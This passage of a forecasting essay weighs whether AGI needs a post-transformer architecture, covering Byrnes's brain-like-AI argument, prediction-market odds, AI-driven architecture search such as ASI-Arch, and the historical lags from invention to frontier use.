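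Finally, the next advance might not be the one required for AGI. A design that greatly reduced the computation needed to process long texts would be a big improvement, but it wouldn't help if the missing ability were continual learning. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the next transformer-sized advance supplies what is missing. The 25 per cent chance within three years then drops to about 8 per cent. I would not defend the one in three figure, but Alexander's argument depends on this probability, and he in effect assumes it is 100 per cent.

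### Would a successor start from scratch?

Alexander also expects a new design to catch up quickly once someone finds it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone found a new design in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

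This is plausible for a design that runs well on today's chips and learns from today's data. Much less would carry over to a successor that needed different processors or huge amounts of first-person video. The laboratory also has to be willing to switch. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals "already lying around". His estimate assumes that one of those proposals works, and it is much more optimistic than a median wait of nine years for an advance that size.

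Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the successor to need hardly any of that compute. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. His argument runs roughly as follows:

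1. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and its design has to fit in a small genome. So there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't yet found.
2. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system has to work its way up from nothing, so it will look unimpressive for a long time.
3. Once it can do meaningful intellectual work at all, it has already solved the hard problems. More speed, more copies and a larger network then take it well past people.

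Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, though he doesn't defend that figure in the essay. He expects the paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050. On this view, needing a new architecture could delay AGI by decades, but nearly all the delay would come before anyone could see progress.

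A commenter on the essay disputes that the change would be abrupt. The commenter argues that a weak version of the new algorithm would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on large clusters long before it could fit on a gaming card. The commenter points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years of work. The commenter also estimates from DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

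The reply is more convincing about the pace. Byrnes's third step works only if researchers overcome every obstacle at about the same time, and the cortex shows only that a good algorithm exists, not that people will discover all of it at once. But the reply doesn't rule out a fast transition, since companies that already own huge clusters could give a compute-efficient algorithm 300 times more compute almost immediately.

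Neither side has much basis for a date. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fall short, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Someone replied that compute has only recently become cheap enough for the search. They roughly estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years. But they didn't think such reasons alone justified a probability of more than about 25 per cent within ten years. The Lindy formula gives 53 per cent for an advance as big as the transformer.

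### Prediction-market odds

Few people trade in prediction markets on whether the transformer will last. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six traders in April 2026. The table gives the latest price found for each question.

| Question | Site | Date | Odds | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | Manifold | 23 February 2026 | 44% | Not shown |
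| Will the first robotic AGI be transformer-like? | Manifold | 7 February 2026 | 31% | 8 |
| Will transformers lose their dominance before 2028? | Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 15% | 6 |
| Will the best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 be transformer-like? | Manifold | 29 October 2025 | 63% | 10 |
| Will a transformer-like model lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027? | Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% | 129 |
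| Nearly the same question | Metaculus | 29 October 2025 | 98% | 19 |

The odds in the last two rows are 34 points apart, even though both concern the state of language benchmarks on the same day, so they are weak evidence. The difference in when the odds were recorded doesn't explain the gap, because the Manifold price was even lower, at 56 per cent, in August 2025. The participants may interpret "transformer-like" differently.

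The market on the first AGI is the most relevant one. Its price applies only if AGI arrives by 2049, since Manifold cancels the question otherwise. The price was 51 per cent on 1 February 2026 and 44 per cent three weeks later. The drop could reflect a real change of opinion or trades by just one or two people.

Manifold uses play money, as The Information notes, and gives each new user 1,000 units of it. In May 2026 the nine traders on another Manifold question, about what AGI will require, gave 7 per cent to transformers alone, 50 per cent to transformers with further breakthroughs, 5 per cent to another kind of large foundation model and 38 per cent to a paradigm shift. They had staked 127 units in total, so one new user could have staked more than all of them combined. The robotic AGI market had the same price and the same eight traders in October 2025 as in February 2026. These figures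 are closer to a small opinion poll than to a market price, and they probably shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

### Could AI find the successor?

The wait could be much shorter if AI systems searched for the replacement. The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, which *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as research without human intervention. In each cycle, a language model picks one of the ten best designs so far, proposes a change and writes the code. The software then trains a small model, fixes bugs if the run fails, and records what the result suggests for the next attempt. The language model can draw on notes from about 100 papers on linear attention.

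The search narrowed in stages:

- ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat the baseline, DeltaNet, and passed the other checks.
- Xu and colleagues chose about 150 of them for tests at 340 million parameters, where 105 set new records among the designs compared.
- They trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

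The best of the five designs averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04. Xu and colleagues compare this with a gain of 0.34 for Mamba-2. But the best design gained 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests that had also guided the search, and only 0.25 on the six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it here, so differences of half a point may not mean much at this scale. The five designs also used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory as DeltaNet and trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly, so some of the lead would disappear if the models were trained for the same computing time instead of on the same amount of text.

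Xu and colleagues first released the work as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and compared it to the move that surprised Go experts in 2016. The results don't support that comparison. The best designs combined the delta rule with extra gates, short convolutions and routes between them, all familiar parts. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas came from, it attributed 6.6 per cent of those in the 105 best designs to originality and the rest to the papers or to earlier experiments. ASI-Arch searched for better forms of linear attention and found slight improvements. It didn't compare the results with full attention or try a different training objective or learning rule.

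*ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports a gain nearly three times Mamba-2's, but it uses the same baseline and a similar collection of notes from 100 papers, so it doesn't look like independent confirmation.

A newer experiment is more impressive as research. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a background in a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering, and kept private notes. In 80 rounds the team trained 63 candidates, each with about 150 million parameters. The winning design adds a second memory to an existing linear attention layer. This memory is a vector that contributes the same context to every query, and the layer updates it before the main memory. Four agents developed the design in turn, and one of them got the final idea from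 another agent's change that had made retrieval worse.

At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new layer beat the one it was based on in every category. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 16.05 to 15.74, and the average on common-sense tests rose from 52.7 to 54.5 per cent. But its lead in finding facts planted in long texts shrank from 4.0 points in the small models to 0.4 in the large ones. The agents could change only the recurrent layer, so this search too stayed within linear attention.

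Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would remain research tools, like code libraries and search engines, rather than become autonomous researchers. Agents that propose a mechanism, test it and learn from another agent's failure already do somewhat more than that, but they work on a problem that people chose and that can be scored quickly with a number. Their trials are also much too small to reveal a steeper scaling curve. One ASI-Arch trial took about 10¹⁷ operations, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 80 million times as many. AI can make proposals and small tests much cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for the large runs that show whether a design keeps its advantage.

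### From invention to frontier use

Past designs took anywhere from months to years to get from a paper to a large model.

| Design | Published | Large model that used it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | About 3 years |
| Linear attention | 2020 | MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | About 4½ years |
| Delta rule in linear attention | 2021 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 5 years |
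| Mamba | 2023 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | About 2½ years |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 months |

Kimi Delta Attention supports Alexander's claim about inherited compute. Moonshot already had the chips, the data and a working recipe, and it changed one part of the model. But the nine months were the end of a much longer process. For three years, there was no efficient way to train models using the delta rule in parallel, and more compute would not have fixed that. The table also leaves out every design that nobody adopted, and closed laboratories may have used some of these ideas earlier than the public record shows.

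So a replacement for the sequence mixer could probably reach frontier models within a year or two of working well in small ones. A design with a new objective, a new learning rule and new kinds of data would probably take longer, unless Byrnes is right about how little compute it needs.

The estimate of delay depends a good deal on how long a new design takes to scale up. If everything else is ready in 2031, the Lindy formula gives a transformer-sized advance a 36 per cent chance of being ready in time if it needs no scaling up, 32 per cent if it needs nine months, and 22 per cent if it needs two and a half years. If it needs five years, the design would have to exist already to be ready in time.
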